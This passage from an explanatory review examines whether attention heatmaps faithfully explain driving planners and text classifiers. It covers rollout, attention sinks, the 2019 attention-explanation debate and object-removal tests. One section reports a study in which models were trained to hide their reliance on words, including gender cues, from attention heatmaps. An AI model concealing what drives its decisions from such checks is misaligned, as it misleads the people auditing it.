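A heatmap labels each token by its position in the image. At the input, this position matches what the token contains, but self-attention copies information between tokens in every layer. After the first layer, a patch that shows a car may also hold information about the traffic light above it. If the action token attends to this patch in the second layer, the heatmap highlights the car, even though the information that changes the action may be about the light.

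Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the effect of this mixing in a small six-layer language model. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. To estimate each word's importance, they replaced the words one at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Attention in the first layer ranked the words similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.69. The correlation was between −0.11 and 0.20 in layers two to five, and 0.29 in the last layer. Several driving studies draw their heatmaps from the last layer, where this model's attention matched word importance only weakly.

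Skip connections also let information affect the action without passing through the attention weights. In Leurent and Mercat's intersection policy, for example, the ego car's speed can change the action through the skip connection even when the ego token has almost no attention weight.

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to account for both mixing and skip connections. Let $V$ be the token vectors that enter a layer and $W$ the layer's attention weights, averaged over heads. If one ignores everything else in the layer, its output is $V+WV=(W+I)V$, where the identity matrix $I$ stands for the skip connection. Dividing by two makes each row sum to one again, and multiplying the results over all $L$ layers traces attention back to the input:

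$$A_\ell=\tfrac12 W_\ell+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

The heatmap is the action token's row of $R$, which contains one number for each original input token. In the verb task, last-layer rollout had a correlation of 0.71 with the word-replacement test, far higher than that of the raw weights, but the correlation varied a lot between sentences (standard deviation 0.24). Rollout had almost no advantage over raw attention in a language model that classified the sentiment of reviews, where both had correlations of only about 0.1 with gradient-based importance.

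Rollout depends on strong assumptions. One is that attention and the skip connection contribute equally in every layer and for every token. To see how much this can matter, imagine a policy with two layers and three tokens: an action token, a car patch and a traffic-light patch. In the first layer, the car patch puts 0.8 of its attention on the light and 0.2 on itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the action token puts 0.8 on the car patch, 0.1 on the light patch and 0.1 on itself. A heatmap of the second layer gives the car eight times the light's weight. Multiplying the layers gives these results:

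| Assumed share of the skip connection | Action token | Car | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Half (rollout) | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Nine tenths | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The attention weights are the same in all three rows, and only the share assumed to pass through the skip connection changes. That change alone takes the light from more than four times the car's weight to less than a quarter of it. In a real network, the share depends on the vectors involved and can differ from token to token.

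Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* that rollout also omits the value and output matrices, the normalisation steps, and the small networks that process each token after attention. Rollout therefore has the same problem as a plain heatmap when a large weight multiplies a small vector. They recommend it for diagnosing how attention spreads through a network, but explicitly do not treat it as a causal explanation.

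Their paper describes another problem, which affects deep networks in particular. It measures how much the rows of $R$ differ with the coefficient

$$\kappa(R)=\tfrac12\max_{i,k}\lVert p_i-p_k\rVert_1$$

where $p_i$ is row $i$ and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The coefficient is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows put their weight on entirely different tokens. When it is small, every row is close to the average row. In networks that Biccari and colleagues trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. If a driving policy behaved the same way, its rollout heatmaps for the first and last points of the planned path would look almost the same, even if different objects determined the two points.

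Rollout also gives the same map whichever output one wants to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points this out for image classifiers, though it also argues that rollout records how a transformer routes information more directly than gradient-based methods do. If a driving policy scores "slower" and "faster" from one action token, rollout produces one map for both, which wouldn't show that a pedestrian raised the score for "slower" while a green light raised the score for "faster".

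### Where surplus attention goes

Because softmax weights must sum to one, an attention head can't attend to nothing. For example, a head that responds to ambulances still has to distribute all of its weight when there is no ambulance, as on most streets. Spreading the weight over the cars would add irrelevant information to the output, so it is better to put it on a token that is present in every scene and adds little.

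Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that language models do something similar with the first few tokens of a text, which they called attention sinks. Above the lowest two layers of Llama-2-7B, attention heads put much of their weight on the first token, whatever it was. They argue that sinks form at the start because these models process text from left to right, so only the first tokens are visible to nearly all later ones.

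They then tested whether the content of the first tokens matters, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. When a larger version of Llama-2 processed a book with only the most recent 1,024 tokens in memory, its perplexity was 5,158, which means it had essentially stopped working. When it kept the first four tokens of the book and the most recent 1,020, its perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised perplexity only slightly, to 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions but their content hardly mattered.

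Testing a heatmap by deleting tokens can therefore mislead. Suppose a patch of sky has a weight of 0.70, a car has 0.15 and everything else has 0.15. Deleting the sky token raises the car's weight to 0.50, and the policy might then brake much harder. That would show that the sky token was keeping the other weights small. It wouldn't show that the policy uses the appearance of the sky to decide when to brake. Keeping the token and changing only its content, as the line-break test did, avoids this confusion.

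Images have no first word, so an attention sink can form somewhere else. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that vision transformers produce some tokens with unusually long vectors, mostly in background areas with little detail. The networks had repurposed these patches for internal computation. The researchers added a few extra input tokens, called registers, which don't correspond to any part of the image and can take over this role. After training with registers, the unusually long vectors disappeared and the attention maps became smoother.

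*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) links these image tokens to the sinks in language models and removes them without retraining, by editing the activations of the neurons that create them. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines outliers as the 2% of tokens with the longest vectors in each model. Every model has a longest 2%, so a researcher who applied this rule to a driving policy would find "outliers" whether or not the policy had sinks. The researcher would also need evidence that these tokens behave differently from the rest.

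A highlighted patch of sky could therefore mean at least two things. The patch may be like BERT's separator token, with a large attention weight but a value vector so small that it adds almost nothing. Or it may store a summary of the scene, such as how dense the traffic is. In that case the weight on it affects the action, but the heatmap highlights the sky even though the information came from the cars.

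Registers can also change the share of attention on cars without changing how much the policy depends on the cars. If registers took over the sky patch's weight of 0.70 in the example above, the car's weight would stay at 0.15, but its share of the attention on the image would rise from 15% to 50%.

### A driving model that attends to the sky

*Discrete-WAM* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like this behaviour in a driving model from the car maker Xiaomi. The model has about a billion parameters and receives camera images, the ego car's state and navigation commands. It first learned from recorded driving, by imitation and by predicting future camera images, and then trained briefly with reinforcement learning. It plans by predicting 40 action tokens, each representing an acceleration.

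Yao and colleagues averaged the attention maps over the action tokens, the 16 heads and the 18 layers. The averaged maps highlight roads, lane markings, vehicles and traffic signs, but they also show consistently high attention on the sky, especially in the front camera's image. To see whether this came from a single layer, the researchers drew separate maps for layers 0, 6, 12 and 17, again averaging over heads and action tokens. Attention was spread broadly over the scene in the early layers and followed lanes, road boundaries and vehicles more closely in the deeper layers. Several of these maps still showed attention on the sky. The paper shows these results as pictures, so it isn't clear what percentage of the attention was on the sky.

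They suspected that the sky patches were acting as sinks or as improvised registers. The model has no registers of its own, and the sky is smooth and nearly always in the same place. To test this, they changed the front camera's image in two ways, using its upper third as a stand-in for the sky. One version masked the upper third, and the other kept only the upper third. The errors were as follows:

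| Front-camera image | Forward acceleration error (m/s²) | Sideways acceleration error (m/s²) | Path error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.475 | 0.914 | 0.770 |
| Upper third masked | 0.476 | 0.916 | 0.772 |
| Only upper third kept | 0.477 | 0.918 | 0.780 |

Masking the upper third of the image moved attention to road boundaries, lane markings, vehicles and signs, but increased the path error by only 2 millimetres. Yao and colleagues therefore conclude that the sky's pixels are not a strong cause of the model's driving decisions, though they allow that the sky may give weak hints about the weather, the light or the horizon's position.

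The result supports the paper's main conclusion, since a model that relied heavily on the sky should have become noticeably worse without it. But the paper also concludes that the lower part of the image is "essential for accurate policy prediction", which the same table does little to support. Removing the lower two thirds, which normally contain the road and most of the traffic, increased the path error by only 1 centimetre, or 1.3%. By this measure, the model relied little on any part of the front image, probably because the ego car's state and the navigation command already predict most of the car's path over the next few seconds. Other camera images may also have helped.

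An average over many scenes can also hide the few where the front image is crucial, such as when a car ahead brakes suddenly. A more informative test would use scenes where the correct action depends on something visible only in that image. If the model then drove badly without the lower part of the image and well without the sky, the contrast between attention and use would be much clearer.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the sky patches are sinks, registers or sources of weak hints. Norm-based analysis could help, because short value vectors would suggest a sink. Another test would be to retrain the model with registers. If the attention weight moved from the sky to the registers and the driving stayed the same, the original model probably wasn't attending to the sky for its appearance.

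### When several tokens carry the same information

A policy can also give a token a large weight without depending on it, because other tokens contain the same information. Suppose the car ahead covers two patches, each with a weight of 0.3, and the road has the remaining 0.4. Each car patch adds 4 times its weight to the braking score, the road adds nothing, and the policy brakes when the score is above 1. The score is 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.4, so the policy brakes. If a researcher deletes either car patch, the other's weight rises to 0.43 and the score is 1.7, so the policy still brakes.

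How the weight is divided between the two patches also doesn't affect the output. Because their values are equal, weights of 0.6 and 0 would produce the same output as 0.3 and 0.3, but a different heatmap. Researchers have looked for such alternative weights in real language models.

Driving policies that use image features from large pretrained models probably have a lot of this redundancy. In *See Less, Drive Better*, Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026) examined patch features from BLIP-2, a model trained on images and text. Each feature mainly describes one patch but also contains information from all the others, mixed in by earlier layers. On average over 10,000 frames, 17 of 64 components accounted for 90% of the variation between patches, so the features of different patches overlap heavily.

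They then trained policies that received only a random selection of patches, chosen anew for every frame. The policies learned by imitation, copying a controller with access to the simulator's internal data. The test measured how long a policy could drive before it left its lane, came too close to something or turned too far off course. Over 14 unfamiliar conditions, such as snow or night driving, a policy that saw half of the patches reached an average of 90.4% of the maximum, and one that saw 30% reached 88.7%. An earlier method that used all of the patches reached 84.2%.

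These results show that a policy can learn to drive without any particular patch in any particular frame. The policies that saw half of the patches were trained with patches missing, so the results don't show that a policy trained on every patch could lose half of them without harm. The study makes it plausible that a patch's attention weight often differs from how much the policy needs that patch, but Mallak and colleagues didn't compare the two.

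The paper's proof that a random selection of patches preserves the main information in a frame assumes that no single patch contributes too much that the others lack. A distant traffic light may violate this assumption, since it can fill one patch and appear nowhere else. It may also belong to the 10% of variation that the 17 components leave out. The driving task consisted of following lanes and avoiding obstacles, so the results can't show what would happen at a traffic light. The policy can probably do without any one road patch, because others carry the same information, but probably still needs to see a few small objects.

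### Decisive heads and empty lanes

Averaging attention over heads can hide a specialised head, and that head may be the one that determines the action. Suppose a layer has six heads. Five of them put 0.30 of their weight on the car ahead and 0.02 on a cyclist, and the sixth puts 0.05 on the car and 0.60 on the cyclist. On average, the car gets 0.26 and the cyclist gets 0.12. Now suppose that an attention weight of 1 on the car would add 0.1 to the braking score in every head, while the same weight on the cyclist would add 0.1 in the first five heads and 3.0 in the sixth. Scaled by the actual weights and summed over the heads, the car's contribution is about 0.16 and the cyclist's is 1.81. The averaged heatmap gives the car more than twice the cyclist's weight, although the cyclist has nearly 12 times the effect on the braking score.

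There are alternatives to the plain average. *GMAR* (2025), a version of rollout, uses gradients to weight each head. Kobayashi and colleagues add up a token's weighted vectors from all heads before measuring the length of the sum, so a head with large values counts for more, and contributions that point in opposite directions cancel out.

Researchers can also examine each head separately, but a model like Discrete-WAM has 288, and it isn't obvious which to trust. In the translation system, heads that added longer vectors tended to be better at matching the English word the system had just processed with its German counterpart, but worse at matching the word it was about to produce, so a head can make a large contribution without being the one that explains the next output.

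A policy sometimes acts because something is missing. For example, it may change lanes because the lane beside it is empty. If its input is a list of vehicles, the empty lane has no token, so it can't receive any attention weight. If its input is an image, the lane is made up of ordinary road patches that may not stand out from the rest of the road.

The empty space can still change the action through the weights on other tokens. Removing the three other cars from the intersection example raises the ego car's weight from 0.09 to 1 and changes the head's output from about (0.42, 1.52) to (1, 0). The later layers can learn to treat this second output as a sign that the way is clear. This may happen in Leurent and Mercat's policy, which also puts its weight on the ego car when the intersection is free. The heatmap then shows little or no attention on other cars, even though the policy may be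 going because none are in the way. A researcher could check this by placing a car in the gap and seeing whether the policy waits.

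## What did experiments on language models establish about attention as explanation?

The best-known tests of whether attention explains a network's output date from 2019, and most of them used small networks that classify text. Two of the papers, *Attention is not Explanation* and *Attention is not not Explanation*, disagree less than their titles suggest. The second accepts some of the first one's main evidence and objects mainly to one experiment.

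Most of the networks were recurrent, meaning they read a text word by word and update a running summary. The usual type, a bidirectional LSTM, reads in both directions, so its vector for each word can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then passes a weighted sum of these vectors to a classifier. Each text therefore has one set of attention weights, and researchers don't have to choose a layer or head.

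### Do the weights agree with other measures of importance?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such networks to judge film reviews, sort news articles, find diagnoses in hospital records, answer questions about a text, and decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then scored each word's importance in two other ways. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted.

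They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the fraction of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. For long film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means they agreed on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The average τ between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.30. When the task was to distinguish hockey posts from baseball posts, both averages were only about 0.1.

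Unimportant words may have lowered these numbers, since their ranking is close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem, but it should also affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was considerably better than attention's agreement with either.

Replacing the recurrent part with a simple one that processes each word separately raised the average τ between attention and gradients to about 0.65 for long film reviews. The average ranged from 0.48 to 0.84 across all the tasks. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the recurrent part mixed information between words before the attention layer.

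### Removing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They asked only whether attention weights show which vectors matter to the attention layer's output, regardless of what those vectors contain. Their networks sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the other weights to sum to one.

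Removing the vector with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, so the weights were informative, but the change was often tiny. In networks that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted class in only about 9% to 14% of texts, although these texts typically had ten sentences or fewer. Part of the reason is probably that the sentences are redundant. In a question about football, for example, several sentences may each show on their own that it is about sport.

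They next removed vectors in order of attention weight, highest first, until the predicted class changed. If attention ranked importance well, a few removals should have been enough. Attention usually needed fewer removals than a random order, but ranking the vectors by gradient often needed fewer still. In every network that mixed information between words, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In some of these tests, a typical text kept its predicted class until almost all its vectors had been removed.

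Mixing words also affected these results. Predictions changed after fewer removals when a network combined only neighbouring words, and after fewer still when it didn't combine words at all. Without mixing, attention was about as good a guide as gradients, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

### Different weights, same prediction

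In the most disputed experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times. For many texts the prediction hardly changed, even when one word had originally received a large weight. They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 in classification tasks. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. They argued that the two words couldn't both be responsible for the prediction, so the original heatmap was misleading.

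Hospital records that led the network to predict diabetes were an exception, because changing the attention weights usually did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these records are such strong evidence that the network has to attend to them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out convincing, but not the search for adversarial weights. The four-token intersection example shows why. Suppose the braking score is the first number of the attention layer's output, 0.42. Moving all 0.24 of the weight on the car ahead to the ego car leaves the score unchanged, because both tokens have a 1 in that position. The new heatmap would no longer show the car ahead, but the network would never produce it, because it computes its weights from queries and keys. Getting the new weights would require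 changing the learned matrices, which would also change the weights in other scenes.

Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, so they didn't show that any working model produces such weights. Many different sets of weights are also bound to give the same result, because a long film review has 179 words on average and the prediction is a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

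These are good objections to the adversarial weights, but the shuffling result is harder to dismiss because it involved no search. If shuffling the weights leaves the prediction the same, it can't have mattered much which words in that text had the large weights.

### What happens when the alternative is a trained model?

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. One checks whether a task needs attention at all. They retrained the network with the attention weights fixed to be equal for all words. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. They dropped the news article and sports tasks from the later tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The same check would be useful for a driving policy, because if a policy retrained with uniform attention drives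 equally well, the original's learned weights probably explain little.

Another test measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs, using eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. On short film reviews, the attention weights were similar from run to run. On the records of patients without diabetes, they varied a lot even between these runs, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for these records are less surprising.

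For the other two tests, they built a real alternative model and a way to judge its weights. They trained an adversary, a complete network that imitates the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. They then gave various sets of weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation, and measured how well it could classify with them. The F1 scores were as follows:

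| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself, so they contain real information about which words matter for the task. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. (For diabetes, the adversary was a poorer classifier to begin with, with an F1 score of 0.690.)

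But useful weights aren't necessarily a faithful explanation. The test shows that the highlighted words help a different network classify the text, which leaves open whether the original network's prediction depended on them. On all four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter could also train an adversarial network that matched the original's F1 score with clearly different attention, although the difference was smaller than when Jain and Wallace altered one text at a time. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should make people hesitate to treat attention as the one true explanation of a prediction.

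Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, doubt that we can conclude much from training an adversary. The adversary has to copy the original model's predictions, including the mistakes, and they argue that this pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and therefore towards similar attention. If so, the test underestimates how different the attention of an equally good model could be.

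### Convincing heatmaps that hide what a model uses

A low attention weight can also be misleading. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to give almost no attention to certain words while still using them. In one task, they joined a sentence from a film review to an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the model had to classify the review as positive or negative. Without the review sentence, BERT was right 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. With ordinary training, it reached 90.8% accuracy and gave the review 59% of its attention. When trained to keep attention off the review, it reached 90.9% accuracy and gave the review less than 0.01%.

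Looking at each head separately wouldn't necessarily reveal the manipulation. In another version, Pruthi and colleagues kept attention on the review low in every head, and accuracy was still 90.7%. Smaller recurrent models lost much of their accuracy on this task, so the larger model was better able to use the review while giving it little attention.

The researchers also tested whether people would notice the manipulation. Models had learned to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, partly from words such as "she" and "Mr". Three graduate students looked at heatmaps and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They judged that it had for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with manipulated attention, even though both models relied on gender. They also rated the manipulated heatmaps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 versus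 3.00 out of 4). The sample is tiny, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

This shows that models can be trained to hide words, but not that they do so without such training. Ordinary attention can still rank the most influential word low. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained a recurrent model to recognise whether a sentence describes one thing as helping or harming another. They identified the most influential word by masking each word in turn. Going down the attention ranking, a reader would pass 73% to 78% of the total weight before reaching that word, compared with an expected 50% for a random ranking.

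Training the attention to match words people had marked as important largely solved the problem on this dataset. On a second dataset of opinions in news texts, people judged the trained heatmaps sensible 93.3% of the time, but the heatmaps were not faithful to the model. Finding the most influential word still took about 17 attempts and 69% of the attention weight, which was worse than the random baseline.

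### Attention to inputs that oppose the decision

Even when a highlighted input matters, it may have pushed the model away from its decision. Attention weights are never negative, so a heatmap can't show whether an input counted for or against the decision. Suppose a driving policy chooses "faster" while most of its attention is on an approaching car. The car may be the strongest reason against "faster", in which case removing it would make the policy more confident in its choice. Someone looking at the heatmap could wrongly conclude that the policy sped up because of the car.

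Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They removed the input with the highest weight, $x^*$, and recorded the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat{y}$:

$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat{y}}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If $\Delta C$ is negative, the model became more confident without the highlighted input, which counts as a violation. Removal can produce unnatural inputs, so they averaged the results over three removal methods.

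Raw attention was wrong about whether an input raised or lowered the model's confidence for 31% of restaurant and business reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about photographs. Random highlighting would be wrong 50% of the time if removing an arbitrary input were equally likely to raise or lower confidence, so 40% is not much better. Norm-based analysis, which accounts for the size of each vector, did about as badly because lengths, like attention weights, are never negative and so can't show that an input lowered confidence.

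Multiplying each weight by its gradient reduced the violations to 2%, 3% and 6% on the same three datasets, because a gradient can be negative. When Liu and colleagues kept the gradient's size but dropped its sign, violations on the photograph questions rose from 6% to 25%. But the method was less reliable on transformers than on simpler models, and violations generally increased with more layers.

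### What carries over to driving policies

Given these results, a large attention weight on a car isn't enough to conclude that the policy braked because of that car. Attention can still be informative, though. In the experiments, the input with the highest weight usually had more effect than a random one, and ordinary attention contained information that another network could use. It's therefore reasonable to use a driving heatmap to choose which objects to test first.

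We can't infer from the correlations in small recurrent classifiers how well attention explains a particular driving policy's decisions. But the low correlations arose mainly because information mixes between tokens, which also happens in transformers, as Abnar and Zuidema's word-replacement test showed. Heatmaps from Leurent and Mercat's intersection policy could be a better guide than those of a deep image transformer, because the policy encodes each vehicle separately before its only attention layer. This makes it similar to the simple text networks in which attention agreed best with gradients, although its second head and skip connection make it more complicated.

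Adversarial attention weights would be unsurprising in a driving policy. A policy that chooses among three actions but attends to 15 vehicles has many more weights than outputs, so different weights will often lead to the same action. Finding them would therefore be little evidence about whether the heatmap shows what drives decisions. Training a second policy that drives equally well with different attention, or comparing policies trained from different random starting values, would be more informative.

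Removal tests are easier to transfer to driving policies, but they need some changes. If a policy chooses between "slower" and "faster", researchers can count removals until the decision flips. For a planner that outputs a path, they would have to measure how far the path moves. Attention sinks also complicate these tests, because deleting one raises the weights on all the other tokens.

The experiments on hidden attention and on the direction of effects included transformers, so their results aren't specific to recurrent networks. Hidden attention is most relevant to driving policies trained with a target for where to attend, since that target can change the heatmap without changing what the policy uses. Liu and colleagues also tested LXMERT, a transformer that combines images and text, and found violations in about 40% of cases. Some driving models also combine images and text, so this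 result is a reason to test them, but it doesn't estimate how often they would show violations, because answering questions about a photograph is a different task from driving.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with averaged attention. It examines what happens when a language model is told not to use a certain word and sometimes uses it anyway. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded, and the words "Do not" received 0.6% both times. These are averages over heads and layers, so a few heads may have behaved differently. A driving policy's average share of attention on pedestrians could similarly be the same in scenes where it stops for them and scenes where it doesn't.

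## Do the objects a driving planner attends to change what it does?

Often they do, but attention is better at showing which car could affect the plan than whether any car does. In the largest test so far, the researchers looked at scenes where removing one car changed the plan, and attention scores identified that car in 98% of those on the simplest roads. But the scores also singled out cars in scenes where no car made much difference, and only about 28% of the cars they singled out on the same roads affected the plan.

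Removal tests are easier to interpret in driving than in text classification, because researchers can take a single car out of a scene. They have used this and similar methods to test attention only in networks trained by imitation, so the results may not apply to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Masking parts of the camera image

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) trained a network to steer from the video of one front camera. They used about 16 hours of human driving, mostly on motorways in clear daylight. The network divides each image into a 20-by-10 grid, gives each cell an attention weight, and multiplies the cell's features by that weight. It then predicts how sharply the driver turned.

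To find out which bright regions affected steering, Kim and Canny scattered 500 random points over each attention map, with more points where attention was high. They clustered nearby points and used the outline of each cluster to define a "blob". They then masked one blob at a time and checked whether the steering changed. They found that 62% of the blobs in one set of recordings and 58% in another had no effect, and they removed such blobs from the heatmaps they show to users.

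They sensibly suggest that the extra blobs appear because attention has to let through every region that might matter, and the rest of the network then identifies what is there. For example, attention often falls on trees and bushes where road signs usually stand. If there is only foliage, masking it changes nothing. On this account, the heatmap shows the regions the network processed, and only some of them affect the steering.

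The percentages count a faint blob the same as a bright one, so 62% of the blobs may hold much less than 62% of the attention. The network also controls only the steering. A car ahead on a motorway usually matters more for speed than for steering, so a blob on that car could have no effect here and still be essential to a policy that also brakes. Kim and Canny judged blobs by whether masking them made the steering prediction less accurate, so they might not have counted a blob that changed the prediction without making it less accurate.

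The paper also describes the masking in two ways. Its introduction describes setting a blob's attention weights to zero, while its method section describes setting the blob's pixels to zero, which turns them black. A black patch never occurs on a real road, so it could change the steering even if the network had not used what the patch covers. The true share of blobs without an effect could then be higher than reported. Zeroing only the weights avoids this problem, but neighbouring cells may still hold information about the blob, because the convolutional layers mix nearby pixels. In that case, the true share could be lower than reported.

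Wang, Devin and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Object-Centric Policies for Autonomous Driving*, built object selection into the policy. A detector finds vehicles and pedestrians, a small network scores each one, and the policy receives the features of the five with the highest scores. The policy also receives a summary of the whole image, which is the only way other objects can affect the action. In a simulator, policies with learned scores drove as well as or better than policies that kept the five largest objects. On real recordings, learned scores gave better predictions of the driver's actions when the policies were trained on 5% of the data, but not when they were trained on all of it. So the scores can help select useful objects, but these comparisons don't measure how much any one of the five changes the action.

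### An expert that sees only one car

In *PlanT*, Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) tested attention by giving another driver the vehicle that received the most attention as input. The planner, also called PlanT, is a transformer that receives a list of the vehicles within 30 metres and the next two segments of the route. It learned to imitate a rule-based program, the expert, in the CARLA simulator. An extra token collects information from the other tokens, and a decoder turns that information into four points of a planned path. To score a vehicle, they added up the extra token's attention weights on that vehicle over all layers and heads.

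In the test, PlanT scores the vehicles but doesn't drive. The expert drives, and the only vehicle it can see is the one with the highest score. Renz and colleagues report the expert's driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other infractions, as a percentage of its score when it sees every vehicle:

| How the vehicle was chosen | Expert's relative driving score |
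|---|---|
| Nearest vehicle | 29.13 |
| Largest effect on PlanCNN's path when removed | 82.83 |
| Highest attention score in PlanT | 96.82 |

PlanCNN is a convolutional planner trained on the same data. It has no attention weights, so each vehicle was removed from its input in turn, and the one whose removal changed the planned path most was chosen.

A score of 96.82 means that PlanT's attention nearly always identified the vehicle the expert needed to see. In one scene, the two nearest vehicles are driving away quickly, and PlanT gives a higher attention score to a more distant car that the ego car would hit if it didn't brake. PlanT also makes mistakes, such as giving the highest score to a car close behind instead of the relevant one.

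However, the score measures how useful the chosen vehicle is to the expert, not whether PlanT relies on it, because the test doesn't use PlanT's own path. If somebody broke PlanT's decoder so that it always planned to go straight ahead at full speed, the attention weights would stay the same and PlanT would still score 96.82.

PlanCNN's lower score could reflect its own mistakes rather than a worse method of explanation. Removing vehicles measures which ones PlanCNN relies on. If PlanCNN relies on the wrong vehicle, the method will correctly report that vehicle, and the expert will then drive badly. A fair comparison would apply both methods to PlanT.

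The expert also makes the test easier, because it brakes for only one vehicle at a time. A driver that had to watch two cars at once would do worse if it saw only one of them, however well PlanT ranked them.

The result is still indirect evidence that attention and behaviour are related. PlanT drives about as well as the expert, with average driving scores of 81 and 77, so it must respond to most of the vehicles that matter. It would be surprising if its attention were so reliably on these vehicles but unrelated to how it drives. But this doesn't show how often the vehicle with the most attention is the one that changes PlanT's path.

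### Attention compared with human judgement

In *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) compared PlanT's attention with the judgement of human drivers. They showed 188 licensed drivers short bird's-eye videos from CARLA and asked them to mark the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they took over the ego car. At least five people saw each of the 409 videos. An object counted as important if three or more people marked it, and as unimportant if at most one did.

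The researchers then ranked the objects in several ways and computed each ranking's average precision, a score up to 1 that is high when the important objects are near the top:

| How the objects were ranked | Average precision |
|---|---|
| All equally important | 0.159 |
| Effect of removal on the planner LAV | 0.466 |
| PlanT's attention | 0.572 |
| Nearness to the ego car | 0.630 |
| Gupta and colleagues' own method | 0.710 |

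Nearness matched human judgement better than PlanT's attention did, although it had done very badly in the test with the expert. Differences between the tests help explain this. The expert saw only the top-ranked vehicle, and the nearest vehicle is often harmless, for instance when it is driving away. The drivers could mark several objects, and nearby ones are often worth watching even if they pose no immediate threat. Gupta and colleagues also point out that PlanT plans only a short distance ahead and usually gives high scores to just a few of the nearest objects.

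Only the removal score is based directly on what changes a planner's path, but it agreed with the drivers less than every other ranking except the one that treated all objects as equal. One reason is that LAV sometimes predicts the wrong path. Another is that people marked cars that might become dangerous. A car in the next lane may deserve attention because it could swerve, even if removing it wouldn't change the current plan. The researchers' own method was better at finding such cars because it also checked whether a vehicle would hit the ego car if it braked hard, sped up or changed lanes.

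Human labels don't measure an object's effect on the planner, so agreement with them is evidence that attention is plausible, not that it is faithful. *Attention Is Not Relevance* cites this study and the PlanT paper as showing that attention can be an accurate proxy for safety-related relevance. That is a generous reading of the human comparison, in which attention did worse than distance.

### Removing one object at a time

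In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed objects from a planner's input, measured how its own plan changed, and compared that change with its attention. They ran this test, which the earlier studies lacked, on more than 80,000 simulated scenes on two CARLA maps.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) developed the planner, PlanT 2.0, to handle pedestrians, obstacles, traffic lights and stop signs as well as vehicles. It learned by imitating PDM-Lite, another rule-based expert, on about 500,000 moments of driving. PlanT 2.0 outputs eight waypoints a quarter of a second apart and 20 path points a metre apart. The third and fourth waypoints set the speed, and the path points determine the steering.

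Lusvarghi and Gozalvez define the relevance of object $o$ as

$$R_o=\max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{\Delta v_{\text{noise}}},\frac{ADE_o}{ADE_{\text{noise}}}\right)$$

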